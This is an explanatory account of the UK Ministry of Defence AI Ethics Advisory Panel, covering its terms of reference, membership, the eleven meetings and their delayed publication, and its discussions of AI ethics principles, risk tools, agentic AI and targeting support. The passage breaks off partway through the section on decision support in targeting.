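# The published minutes and transparency record of the UK Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel

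## The panel and the papers released about it

The Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel is a group of officials, military officers and outside experts that advises the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) on the ethics of using artificial intelligence. It first met on 1 March 2021. Its remit covers every use the MoD might make of AI, including back-office work and logistics as well as weapons. The panel has no decision-making power, and the MoD describes it on gov.uk as an advisory body, not a formal board within the ministry's governance.

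The panel grew out of work on ethical principles for military AI. The MoD drafted these principles with help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that advised on responsible uses of data and AI. CDEI wrote in a 2022 blog post, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence*, that it had also helped create the panel. The MoD published five principles in June 2022 in a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which listed the panel's members in an annex. By then the panel's work had already shifted to putting the principles into practice. The ministry does this mainly through JSP 936, its 2024 internal rulebook on dependable AI.

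It is unclear whether the panel still exists. The latest minutes that appear to be public are from its eleventh meeting, in December 2025. The gov.uk page still described the panel in the present tense in August 2026. That autumn, however, the campaign group Drone Wars UK wrote in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that the MoD had replaced the panel with a new "AI Expert Advisory Group". It made this claim in a single sentence and gave no date for the change.

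### Terms of reference

The terms of reference published by the Ministry of Defence are short and undated. Drone Wars UK obtained a copy through a freedom of information request, and its *Military AI* (2023) gives the copy's date as 6 April 2020, almost eleven months before the panel's first meeting. That date would fit the future tense in the terms, under which the ministry "will convene" the panel.

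Under the terms, the panel provides "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" as the MoD develops, maintains and applies a set of ethical principles for AI, builds a framework for implementing them across defence, and sets up governance and decision-making processes to assure ethical outcomes. The Permanent Secretary, the MoD's most senior civil servant, chairs the panel and is responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics policy. The terms give members no direct channel to ministers or Parliament.

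The panel meets formally at most once a quarter, with extra meetings if needed, and members commit about two hours a quarter to these meetings. They may also have to comment on draft documents between meetings, and they see relevant publications before release. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), the MoD policy team for this area, acts as secretariat. It briefs the chair and members, sends out agendas and papers at least 48 hours ahead, and writes the minutes, which the terms said the ministry would not publish. Outside members may talk publicly about AI in defence in general terms, but they may not disclose details of the discussions beyond what the MoD has released or pass on its papers without authorisation.

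The panel has departed from its terms in several ways. The Permanent Secretary chaired only the first meeting, and the Second Permanent Secretary, the ministry's second most senior civil servant, chaired most of the later ones. The panel also did not meet quarterly. After the two meetings in March 2021, meetings were at least about four months apart, and four of the gaps lasted roughly six or nine months.

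The rule on conflicts of interest was also slow to take effect. Members must disclose conflicts before taking part in any business, the Permanent Secretary decides whether a conflict rules someone out, and the ministry is supposed to publish the interests alongside its other information about the panel. Yet the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Record of Decisions* (2022) records that in July 2022 members discussed declarations as necessary only if the panel gained more formal powers. Nearly two years later, the DAU undertook to contact members and compile their interests, according to the "other business" section of the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for 24 May. The gov.uk page's summary of its contents mentions the terms, the membership and the minutes, but not a register of interests.

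### Members

Membership is by invitation. The only separate membership list (Ministry of Defence, 2024) shows fifteen members in January 2024, nine from outside the ministry and six who were its own officials and officers.

Four of the nine outsiders were full-time academics. Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth and David Whetham of King's College London work on military or applied ethics. Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute works on digital ethics, and Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton directed a national research hub on trustworthy autonomous systems. Nick Colosimo is an engineer at BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, and a visiting professor at Cranfield University. Darrell Jaya-Ratnam runs the firm DIEM Analytics. Tabitha Goldstaub founded the company CognitionX and chaired the AI Council, which advised the government. Merel Ekelhof, a former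 United Nations disarmament researcher, was on exchange at the US Department of Defense's AI office and sat on the panel in a personal capacity.

Richard Moyes is the panel member furthest from the defence establishment. He is co-founder and managing director of Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons it considers unacceptable. The group is named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. In the minutes, "Article 36" usually means this legal review and only sometimes Moyes's group.

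Some of the academics have working ties to the ministry. Taddeo was also an ethics fellow of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MoD's research body, and presented Dstl-commissioned research to the panel in April 2023. A team led by Whetham won a competitive Dstl contract in 2024 to build a training tool on AI ethics. Both ties appear in the ministry's own papers, and they show that an "outside expert" may still have a stake in the MoD's work.

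The outside membership hardly changed. Ten outsiders attended the first meeting, and nine of them were still listed as members in January 2024. The tenth, the Oxford international lawyer Dapo Akande, attended both meetings in March 2021, sent apologies for the next two and does not appear in the papers after that. According to the attendance lists, Lee and Taddeo were the only outside members who attended all eleven meetings; Goldstaub attended two. The officials on the panel changed as people moved between posts. The terms reserve places for four office-holders: the Chief Scientific Adviser, the Director General for Security Policy, the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for Military Strategy and Operations, and the Director for Strategy. All four attended in March 2021, but none of them attended in September 2024. Chris Moore-Bick, the ministry's head of defence science and technology policy,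 attended every meeting.

### The eleven meetings

| Date | Chair | Type of document | Main item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | Stephen Lovegrove, Permanent Secretary | Minute | Draft ethical principles |
| 26 March 2021 | Dominic Wilson, Director General for Security Policy (acting chair) | Minute | Revised principles, tried out on example uses |
| 7 October 2021 | Laurence Lee, Second Permanent Secretary | Minute | How to implement the principles |
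| 5 July 2022 | Laurence Lee | Record of Decisions | Implementation; the panel's future role |
| 19 April 2023 | Damian Parmenter, Director General for Delivery and Strategy | Readout and Actions | Draft implementation paper; a method for interpreting the principles |
| 15 September 2023 | Paul Lincoln, Second Permanent Secretary | Minute | Workshops with three AI project teams |
| 25 January 2024 | Paul Lincoln | Minute | House of Lords report; AI for battlefield triage; the panel's future |
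| 24 May 2024 | Unclear: Second Permanent Secretary's remarks, but no chair listed | Minutes | JSP 936 in practice; urgent purchases of AI systems |
| 26 September 2024 | Paul Lincoln | Minutes | Ethics training tool; toolkit for assessing ethical risk |
| 19 February 2025 | Paul Lincoln | Minutes | Agentic AI (systems that act towards a goal with some independence) |
| 3 December 2025 | Tim Dafforn, Chief Scientific Adviser | Minutes | Refresh of responsible AI policy; decision support systems in targeting |

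The changes in document type are less significant than they appear. The July 2022 paper is titled "Record of Decisions", but the panel does not make decisions. The paper summarises a discussion and lists two action points, both for the DAU.

In the Ministry of Defence's second *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* minute (2021), the secretariat announced the next session for 5 July 2021. No record of that session has surfaced, and it probably never took place. Parmenter welcomed members to the "fifth meeting" in April 2023, and the count comes to five only if the panel did not meet between March and October 2021. The panel did have some contact with the ministry in between, because the Ministry of Defence's third *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* minute (2021) refers to small wording changes made after written responses from the panel. This correspondence may have replaced the July session, though nobody recorded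 that it did. The October minute put the next meeting early in the new year, but it took place in July 2022, so dates for future meetings in these papers are best read as intentions.

Two file names give a date one day later than the minutes themselves. The file name for the ninth meeting gives 27 September 2024, but the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) gives Thursday 26 September. The file name for the eleventh gives 4 December 2025, but the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) gives Wednesday 3 December. The dates in the minutes are almost certainly right, because their weekdays match the calendar.

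The May 2024 minutes open with the Second Permanent Secretary welcoming members and making several points, but they don't list that post among those who attended or those who declined. The secretariat may have left Lincoln off the list by mistake, or someone else may have delivered his opening remarks. The secretariat also seems to have carried job titles over from one meeting to the next, so the attendance lists need to be read with some care. The July 2022 list, for example, names both Nick Jennings, who was present, and Goldstaub, who sent apologies, as chair of the AI Council.

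### How to read the minutes

The minutes are summaries written by the ministry's own policy team. The word "we" in them generally means the MoD, especially in 2024, as in statements that "we" have published a rulebook or are developing guidance. The minutes record no votes and rarely show how many members held a given view.

The minutes vary by date in how often they identify who expressed a view. In the Ministry of Defence's first *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* minute (2021), the secretariat put the speaker's initials before most remarks, so readers can see that Moyes wanted accountability separated from control, and that Ekelhof agreed but doubted whether control was a relevant idea beyond weapons systems. ("PL" there is Peter Lee, as Paul Lincoln had not yet arrived.) The minutes of the second meeting, later the same month, have no initials, and many entries are only questions beginning with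 "whether". These entries show that a subject came up, but not who raised it or how anyone answered. The July 2022 minutes name some speakers, and the April 2023 minutes name most. From September 2023 onwards, the minutes generally name the presenters and introduce the discussion with a phrase such as "the following points were made".

The lack of names in the later minutes matters more than it might for a wholly independent committee, because the panel's members include officials and military officers. The first minute records remarks by the Chief Scientific Adviser and a serving lieutenant general under the words "the panel noted", alongside those of the academics. An unattributed criticism or endorsement in the later minutes could therefore have come from an official, an officer or an independent expert, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the independent experts' view.

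The ministry marked redactions with rows of plus signs or asterisks. In the three papers from 2021, it removed the names of junior officials and a small number of remarks. It cut five whole comments and part of a sixth from the record of the first meeting. Half of these were on international approaches to AI ethics. The ministry removed more from the July 2022 record. The opening paragraph and four sub-paragraphs of the item on implementing the principles are redacted, as is part of the passage on the panel's future role.

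The heaviest cuts are in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Readout and Actions* (2023), from April of that year. Moore-Bick presented a draft paper on implementation, but its title and the whole summary of its contents have been removed, as has most of Taddeo's presentation. In the discussion that followed, several speakers' names are followed only by plus signs, including those of Colosimo and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of Strategic Command. The surviving fragments include Moyes's remark that there was not yet a clear sense of direction and Lee's insistence that members should not answer for the department's actions. With so much of the discussion removed, it is hard to judge how representative these fragments are.

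The minutes from September 2023 onwards have no visible redactions. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) for 25 January still have "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE" at the head of each page, a marking for routine government information that needs extra care, but nothing is blanked out. Junior officials now appear by job title, which removes one reason for redaction. Another likely reason is that the secretariat was now writing for the public. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record a commitment to publish the minutes of future meetings, and anyone drafting with that in mind can leave out a sensitive point instead of redacting it afterwards, though a redaction marked by a row of plus signs at least shows where something is missing. The later minutes are easier to read but not necessarily fuller. One entry from September 2024 consists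 of "Observations on terminology (AI ethics versus Responsible AI)", without saying what the observations were.

### Papers that are not public

Very little of the panel's paperwork seems to be available apart from the terms of reference, the members' list and the eleven meeting records. No separate agendas have turned up, nor have any of the secretariat's papers to members or the members' written comments. Drone Wars UK complained in 2023 that the MoD was refusing to publish reports prepared for the panel, and the later releases do not appear to include them.

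The minutes show roughly which documents are missing. The panel reviewed at least two drafts of the ethical principles in March 2021, and at the second meeting CDEI introduced a paper that set out the main ethical risks and applied each principle to a set of example uses. The action points of July 2022 called for one paper on the ministry's implementation plans and another on options for the panel's future. The redacted draft of April 2023 is also missing, as are the responses the DAU asked members to send afterwards. At the tenth meeting, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for 19 February, a DAU adviser said the next meeting would receive an analysis of statements on responsible AI from across defence, but the December minutes do not mention it.

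Some of this material is public in finished form. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, for example, contains the principles. But under the terms of reference, outside members may not release the drafts or the comments on them without the MoD's permission.

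## How the minutes came to be published, and how regularly

### The original rule

The Ministry of Defence's terms of reference for the panel ruled out publishing its minutes but left them open to freedom of information (FOI) requests, which are legal requests for documents held by a public body. The body can withhold parts of the documents under exemptions in the law, and it can send the rest to the requester without publishing it online.

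This right was of little use to people who had never heard of the panel, which the MoD did not disclose until June 2022. The terms promised that the ministry would make the membership public, but at the third meeting, in October 2021, members were still asking for their names to be published. The ministry named them in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022, when the panel had existed for fifteen months and met three times.

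The minutes first came out through a freedom of information request. In August 2023 Drone Wars UK posted the terms of reference and the minutes of the first five meetings on its website, with the ministry's redactions. The group complained that the MoD refused to publish them itself, although the ministry's own ethical principles call for its processes to be as transparent as possible. It also pointed out that outside members had repeatedly asked for more openness. One of them, Mariarosaria Taddeo, had told a House of Lords committee that the subject came up at every meeting.

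### The Lords inquiry and the decision to publish

The House of Lords set up that committee, the select committee on AI in weapon systems, in January 2023. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, including one from Drone Wars UK. The MoD sent its procurement minister, the Second Permanent Secretary and the deputy commander of Strategic Command to give evidence.

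The MoD changed its position while the inquiry was still under way. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2023) for 15 September, Paul Lincoln opened the sixth meeting by noting that the ministry and some panel members had given evidence to the Lords, and that interest in the panel was growing. He said the MoD wanted to publish minutes "proactively" and was considering an annual transparency report. The meeting produced an agreement that the ministry would publish the minutes of future meetings and "work towards" a transparency report. The agreement did not cover the first six meetings, but the MoD later published those minutes too.

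Lincoln's remarks make the Lords inquiry the best-documented reason for the change. The Drone Wars UK release a month earlier may also have mattered, though the minute does not mention it, because with five of the records already online, the MoD had little to gain by keeping them off its own site. The committee's final report came out eleven weeks after the September meeting, so it cannot have been the cause.

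In November 2023 the committee published a letter from the MoD about the panel. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2024) for 25 January summarises the letter. The ministry told the committee that transparency and challenge were central to its approach. It said it was "exploring options" for communicating the panel's work, including publishing the terms of reference, membership and minutes, and "potentially" an annual transparency report. This was weaker than the September agreement, in which the MoD had already said it would publish minutes. The letter may be part of the correspondence of James Cartlidge, then the procurement minister, since the web page of the House of Lords' *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* lists an annex to a letter from him.

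The January minute describes the letter as an answer to a Lords recommendation made "earlier last year". The committee did not report until 1 December, so either it had raised the point during the inquiry or the secretariat got the order of events wrong.

The letter did not satisfy the committee. In its report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, it noted the MoD's claim that transparency and challenge were central to the ministry's approach and wrote that "we have not found this yet to be the case". The committee was probably replying to the November letter, which made the claim in very similar words. UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution* (2023) set out the committee's wider concern that the government needed public confidence and "democratic endorsement" for its use of AI, above all in autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) described the committee's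 members as coming entirely from the core of Britain's political and security establishment, and its report as "hardly radical", so these were not the views of campaigners against military AI.

When the panel discussed the report in January 2024, one attendee said the attention to its transparency had been helpful and that the MoD should publish as much detail as possible. The ministry said its "immediate next step" was to publish minutes "in the coming month". The UK Government's formal reply, *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), came out in February, but the minutes were apparently not published that month.

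The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. One peer welcomed the government's review of the panel's role, including its response to "our recommendation to increase transparency" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The MoD seems to have uploaded the first seven sets of minutes on the same day. The debate may have given officials a deadline, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Publication dates and delays

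The upload dates in the table are inferred from each file's address on the government's server, which includes an identifier that appears to encode the time of upload. The MoD has not confirmed these dates. The identifier is good evidence of when a particular copy reached the server, but officials may have made the file public some days later. They may also have replaced an earlier version, in which case the minutes first went online before the date in the table.

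| Meeting | Date | Days since previous meeting | Inferred upload | Days from meeting to upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March 2021 | – | 19 April 2024 | 1,145 |
| 2 | 26 March 2021 | 25 | 19 April 2024 | 1,120 |
| 3 | 7 October 2021 | 195 | 19 April 2024 | 925 |
| 4 | 5 July 2022 | 271 | 19 April 2024 | 654 |
| 5 | 19 April 2023 | 288 | 19 April 2024 | 366 |
| 6 | 15 September 2023 | 149 | 19 April 2024 | 217 |
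| 7 | 25 January 2024 | 132 | 19 April 2024 | 85 |
| 8 | 24 May 2024 | 120 | 16 December 2024 | 206 |
| 9 | 26 September 2024 | 125 | 16 December 2024 | 81 |
| 10 | 19 February 2025 | 146 | 28 March 2025 | 37 |
| 11 | 3 December 2025 | 287 | 30 March 2026 | 117 |

The minutes are consistent with the 19 April date. At the January 2024 meeting the MoD was still promising to publish, and by the eighth meeting, on 24 May, it had published the "previous panel minutes", according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes of that meeting. The first batch must therefore have gone online between the two meetings.

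The minutes of the first meeting took more than three years to appear because of the old rule, not because of slow administration. The public had a shorter wait, since Drone Wars UK posted the first five records about eight months before the MoD did. The six meetings from September 2023 onwards are a fairer test of the new policy. Their minutes took an average of 124 days to appear, and the fastest took 37 days. The MoD had promised the January 2024 minutes within about a month, but they took nearly three months.

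The ministry posted the minutes of the sixth and eighth meetings only after the panel had met again. For example, outsiders could not have responded to the panel's May 2024 discussion before the September meeting.

The MoD also made the process sound more regular than it was. In May 2024 it said it would go on publishing minutes "as a matter of routine", and it repeated this almost word for word at the next two meetings. According to the September 2024 minutes, the chair said the MoD had published "previous minutes", but if the inferred dates are right, the May minutes did not go online for another 81 days. The statement was accurate when he repeated it in February 2025, because all nine earlier sets were available by then. The December 2025 minutes don't include it, but the MoD published them anyway.

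The MoD does not seem to have changed its rule against publishing the minutes. The rule is still in the terms of reference on gov.uk, on the same page as the minutes. The commitment to routine publication therefore rests on what chairs told the panel, and the ministry could drop it without amending the terms.

### How often the panel met

Under its terms, the panel could hold at most one formal meeting a quarter. At the first meeting, the MoD planned to hold one every quarter, as Drone Wars UK noted from the released minute. The panel would then have met about twenty times between March 2021 and December 2025, but it met eleven times.

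The average gap between meetings was 174 days, nearly twice the length of a quarter. It rises to 190 days if we exclude the 25-day gap between two meetings in March 2021, when the ministry was drafting its principles. The Ministry of Defence describes the panel on gov.uk as meeting "several times a year". It met three times in both 2021 and 2024, twice in both 2023 and 2025, and once in 2022.

Drone Wars UK argued in 2023 that the slipping timetable and the move to less senior chairs showed that the MoD's commitment was fading. The gaps between the first five meetings grew each time, which gives this view some support. But the secretariat may have lengthened at least one of the long gaps by waiting for the Defence AI Strategy, which the MoD postponed from October 2021 to June 2022. The panel held its fourth meeting a month after the strategy was published.

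After April 2023 the panel met five times in a row at intervals of 120 to 149 days, its most regular period, so the later record does not fit a steady decline either. The panel then went 287 days without meeting in 2025, the year the MoD received the Strategic Defence Review, a broad review of defence policy, and reorganised. Chris Moore-Bick, who by then also headed the DAU, told members in December that the "detailed mechanics" of the new structure were still being worked out.

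According to the December 2025 minutes, members told the Ministry of Defence that it could do more to give the panel time to inform policy by holding meetings more often. The DAU agreed to draw up a forward plan with a "regular rhythm" of meetings and share it with the panel, but no such plan has been found.

### Conflicts of interest and the transparency report

Two of the MoD's other promises about openness appear to have gone unfulfilled. One was to publish members' conflicts of interest. When the DAU undertook in May 2024 to compile these, it described publication as something the panel had "previously discussed" as part of a commitment to transparency, though the terms had required it from the start. None of the three later sets of minutes mentions the subject, and no register of members' interests seems to be public. The January 2024 Ministry of Defence membership list gives only names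 and posts.

The minutes do reveal some interests. In September 2024 David Whetham presented the training tool that his team was building for Dstl, and in February 2025 Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems gave the panel an industry view of agentic AI. The minutes record no formal declaration of interest in either case. Neither case suggests anything improper, because the MoD had invited both men to speak about their own work and everyone present knew who employed them. A register would be more useful for interests that a job title does not reveal, such as shareholdings, consultancies or research grants from defence suppliers. The published papers do not show whether any members have these.

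The transparency report made even less progress. In September 2023 the MoD agreed to work towards a report that would "capture the breadth of panel discussions". By January 2024 it was considering "options for a future transparency report", and members agreed this would be useful. Two of the other options under the same heading, having the panel review a wider range of case studies and having members advise the Defence AI Centre (the MoD's hub for AI projects), had little to do with informing the public. The minutes do not mention a transparency report after that meeting, and the MoD does not appear to have published one.

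The ministry kept its promise to disclose the panel's membership, but the list is now out of date. It names Lincoln as chair and Vernon Gibson as Chief Scientific Adviser. By December 2025, Tim Dafforn was Chief Scientific Adviser, and the ministry had not decided who would chair the panel in future.

### The panel's status in 2026

Dafforn chaired the December 2025 meeting only as a stand-in for the Director General Transformation. In June 2026, the government announced a successor of some kind to the panel. The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, a unit meant to get AI tools to the armed forces quickly, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. It also said the MoD would "establish a new AI Expert Advisory Group", "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel and made up of "technical, frontier,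 ethical and operational delivery experts".

The government did not say in the announcement whether the new group would build on the panel's work by replacing the panel or by working alongside it. That autumn, Drone Wars UK wrote that the MoD had replaced the panel and that the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. Drone Wars UK overlooked the government's promise to include ethical experts, although the group's name no longer includes the word "ethics" and ethics is now one of four specialisms. Drone Wars UK cited no document for the replacement, so it may have had separate information or may have been interpreting the June announcement.

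The gov.uk page describes the panel in the present tense, but this is weak evidence that the panel still existed. In August 2026 the page also still named the Second Permanent Secretary as chair, eight months after the MoD had told members that the future chair was undecided, so officials had probably not updated the text.

The lack of new minutes is not conclusive either. The May 2024 minutes took 206 days to appear, so the panel could have met in the summer of 2026 without any record being public by early December. More direct evidence came in November 2026, when the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the panel had not met since December 2025. If so, by mid-September the gap between meetings was already the longest in the panel's history. The Bureau's report and the June announcement make it likely that the panel has stopped working in its old form, whether or not the MoD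 has formally closed it.

No membership list, terms of reference or minutes for the AI Expert Advisory Group seem to be public. The June announcement did not name a chair, give a date for a first meeting or say whether the MoD would publish the group's minutes. The ministry's earlier promises of routine publication applied only to the ethics panel.

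## What the panel discussed

The panel spent its first two meetings on the draft principles, which the MoD later published under five headings: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. When Laurence Lee took over as chair in October 2021, he told members that the ministry had to move from principles to implementation. For the next three years, members mostly discussed how project teams should apply the principles. From 2024 they also looked at particular uses of AI, and in 2025 they turned to AI agents and to software that helps choose targets.

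Mariarosaria Taddeo told the House of Lords committee that panel members had only an hour and a half for discussion and "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023).

### Who should apply the principles, and how

At the October 2021 meeting, Chris Moore-Bick said the ministry would concentrate on procurement, education, research and development, and operations. According to the Ministry of Defence minute, members then discussed whether Head Office should lead the work or leave development teams to set up their own ethical practices. The secretariat noted that members considered the advantages and disadvantages, but did not list them. Members also discussed how much ethical auditing defence required and the need to check that existing AI projects followed the principles. They wanted attention to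 how people and organisations work, as well as to testing the technology.

By July 2022 the discussion was more practical. Peter Lee suggested legal and ethical checklists for practitioners. Nick Colosimo proposed a matrix that would set the stages of a system's life against the "defence lines of development", the MoD's standard list of what a military capability needs, such as training, equipment and personnel. The result would be a "heatmap of compliance". Taddeo replied that the ministry should avoid being too prescriptive and instead offer a method, with guidance on trade-offs.

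A checklist makes it easy to compare projects and spot omissions, but teams can't use it to decide how much reliability to give up for speed. Taddeo's approach deals with that problem, but only works if teams have the skill to make such judgements. The Ministry of Defence record also includes a request for both firm red lines and an understanding of what operators could trade away.

Members looked for lessons in the legal reviews that the UK already carries out on new weapons under Article 36. They saw value in using mixed teams of specialists and working with projects from the concept stage, but doubted that the MoD could simply adapt the process to systems that learn. They noted that Article 36 is about a weapon's effect on the human body, whereas a review of AI would be more about discrimination and algorithmic bias. This somewhat overstates the difference, since a legal review also has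 to consider whether a weapon can be aimed at soldiers and not civilians.

In the heavily redacted record of April 2023, Darrell Jaya-Ratnam observed that a system could meet every safety requirement and still be used unethically, and asked whether the ministry's assurance requirements had a gap there. He wanted the principles grounded in practical examples. Richard Moyes also thought concrete case studies would help, according to the Ministry of Defence readout.

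### What project teams and defence organisations reported

In September 2023, the panel received its case studies, which came from workshops CDEI and the DAU had held with three AI project teams. One team worked on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, another worked on improving command and control, and the third was exploring whether AI could predict the redeployment of service personnel. All three said they were using AI to improve human decision-making, not replace it.

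CDEI found that the teams took ethical risks very seriously. Existing MoD procedures already covered some of the principles well, but others needed specific attention, though the minute does not identify which. CDEI recommended more guidance on when and how to consider ethics during development. It also suggested common tools, such as standard information sheets for models and datasets, and said the MoD should build the principles into its dealings with suppliers.

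The panel broadly supported the ministry's approach. Members thought workshops could guard against "ethics washing" where checklists alone might not. They warned that knowledge of a system's risks could be lost when a project changed hands, such as from developers to operational users. They also wanted the ministry to consider that people might misuse a system or fail to use it, and to help teams balance the principles against military necessity.

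This evidence was useful but limited, because the teams were describing their own work and CDEI was reporting on principles it had helped to write. The minute gives no example of a team changing a system because of the principles.

By May 2024 the MoD had issued JSP 936 internally. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the later public version as covering ethics governance, quality, safety, security and assurance. The ministry asked the panel for advice on putting the rules into practice, not for comments on the text. It set aside 55 minutes for this, including briefings from the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and supports the navy's submarines.

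The Army was setting up an AI centre to help its senior accountable officer oversee risk and to build "a comprehensive understanding of the Army's AI portfolio", which suggests it did not yet have that understanding. The submarine agency repeated the government's public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control at all times, regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems. The agency planned to fit AI into its existing safety procedures. The Ministry of Defence's summaries of the two briefings do not describe any particular AI system.

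Attendees warned against letting ethical risk assessment become a "tick-box exercise", because the risks differ with each use and teams have to find acceptable trade-offs. They also said that commanders would need more than a basic training package, and that manufacturers should build in a "dial" for human involvement instead of an on-off choice. Another entry records praise for the two briefings as proof of "how seriously we take our responsibility", where the "we" suggests an official was speaking.

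Four months later, 18 Responsible AI Senior Officers were in post, one for each defence organisation. The ministry told the panel that they were still "in the foothills", working out how to fit the new duties into existing reporting and how to find the resources.

### The risk assessment toolkit

JSP 936 requires every team using or developing AI to assess its ethical risks. In September 2024 a specialist from Dstl showed the panel a toolkit for doing so. The Ministry of Defence minutes describe a process in two stages:

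1. The project team carries out an initial triage. It identifies the potential benefits of the system, the ethical risks and possible ways to reduce them, using a five-question template, question sheets based on the principles and a library of example uses.
2. If any ethical risk scores medium or higher, the team consults relevant specialists and other people with an interest in the project to understand the risk better and reduce it. High and very high risks also need more senior approval, with support from ethics experts.

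The score depends on how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. It determines who must own the risk, because Dstl matched the toolkit to the approval levels in JSP 936. The team keeps a log of the risks, the benefits it hopes for and the steps it has taken.

Most projects' treatment would therefore depend on the first stage. Under the process described in the minutes, a team that scored its own project as low-risk would not have to consult anyone else. The minutes do not mention an independent check on the initial score. They also do not include a worked example, so it is hard to tell what would count as a medium risk.

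Attendees asked who would be responsible for updating the log and where the MoD would find the experts it needed. They suggested offering fewer options at the second stage and adding a way for users to give feedback. The chair had opened the meeting by saying that work on the toolkit was complete, but the presenter said Dstl was still refining it for a later part of JSP 936.

### Training cards for developers

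At the same meeting, David Whetham presented a training tool, a joint project with a firm called Compass Ethics. It followed a set of playing cards on military ethics, which the team had turned into an app and translated into 12 languages. The new cards would give developers questions to discuss and a QR code linking to further material. The panel agreed that nobody should use them as a box-ticking exercise.

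Whetham returned with a nearly finished version in February 2025. He compared its structure to a tree. The roots are the values of the armed forces, the stem is the overlap between those values and the AI principles, the leaves are prompts and questions, and the fruit are case studies.

The cards are now on a public website. One of them, *The UK's AI Principles*, pairs each principle with military values, for example human-centricity with courage and respect for others, and reliability with discipline. It tells developers that anticipating ethical problems could be a "selling point". A disclaimer says that using the tool does not remove the need for a risk assessment under JSP 936. The cards are meant to start a conversation early, but they give teams no way to decide whether their system is acceptable.

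### Casualty triage by drone

The most detailed case study in the minutes came from panel member Peter Lee's own research. In January 2024 he presented ATRACT, a three-year project at four universities with funding from UK Research and Innovation. The researchers were developing a proof of concept for a drone-based system to help frontline medics decide which casualties to treat first in the "platinum ten minutes" after an injury.

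The drones would have to work together in contested airspace, avoid moving obstacles and collect data on wounded soldiers without giving the medic too much information. Lee's team was creating an ethics checklist to complete at regular intervals, along with written statements on ethical considerations.

Attendees worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and saw training as a key part of preventing it. They asked whether the system would help or hinder medics thinking under pressure, and how to test the medic and machine as a team. They also raised humanitarian law on "prioritisation and triage", but the Ministry of Defence minute gives no details. Under the Geneva Conventions, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another, so a system that favoured a side's own troops, or those likely to return to combat soonest,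 would be a legal problem as well as an ethical one.

### Urgent purchases

In May 2024 the ministry asked how urgent capability requirements, its process for buying equipment quickly when operations require it, should balance speed against assurance. The war in Ukraine had persuaded officials that such purchases might soon include AI.

One argument was that a "small island nation" needs agile procurement and that the urgent process was a useful blueprint. Others stressed testing. The most developed argument started from the idea that people trust a system, as they trust air travel, when it is sufficiently reliable, explainable and predictable. A rushed purchase leaves less time for testing, so the buyer knows less about how predictable the system is, and the ministry might have to compensate by making it more explainable.

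Another entry in the minutes records an objection to this, that it is "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed. The objection is strong, because an explanation may help an operator judge a single output but is a poor guide to how often the system will fail in untested conditions. Attendees also pointed out that some legal requirements are fixed however urgent the need. The minutes record no conclusion on how much testing an urgent purchase could skip.

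### AI agents

In February 2025, the panel mainly discussed agentic AI. The minutes distinguish agents, which have some independence in pursuing a goal, from AI that simply responds to inputs. The chair asked what new benefits and risks agents brought, how to manage them, and whether the Ministry of Defence's AI policy would have to change.

The panel heard three talks. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, described how language models might move from conversation to taking actions. His examples included software that books holidays or declines requests by email, and AutoGPT, an early agent whose user still had to authorise every action. Steven Meers of Dstl saw possible uses in command and control, logistics and knowledge management. He placed agents on three scales: capability, range of tasks, and how much they do without a human. His concerns included false outputs, loss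 of human skills and use by adversaries.

Colosimo argued that "unbounded agency would create unbounded risk", and proposed limiting agency with established engineering methods. Designers can add independent safeguards, check a system's behaviour while it runs and let operators set its bounds. A self-driving car, for instance, can carry radar and other sensors so that it doesn't rely on one source of information. He thought such methods could constrain physical systems such as drone swarms, but that cyber applications might be harder. He also acknowledged that greater agency helps a system cope with complicated tasks and surroundings but makes its behaviour more complex.

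Attendees noted that every additional agent adds possible points of failure. They also discussed how hard it is to give an agent a clear goal, because people are usually poor at describing what they want. They said that existing benchmarks were not yet effective and that defence needed its own tests of humans and machines working together. The minutes record no answer to the chair's question about whether to change the policy.

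### Decision support in targeting

Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) spoke to the panel in December 2025 about AI-enabled decision support systems, concentrating on their use in military targeting. These systems organise information for a person making a decision. They shape the decision to use force, though they don't fire weapons.

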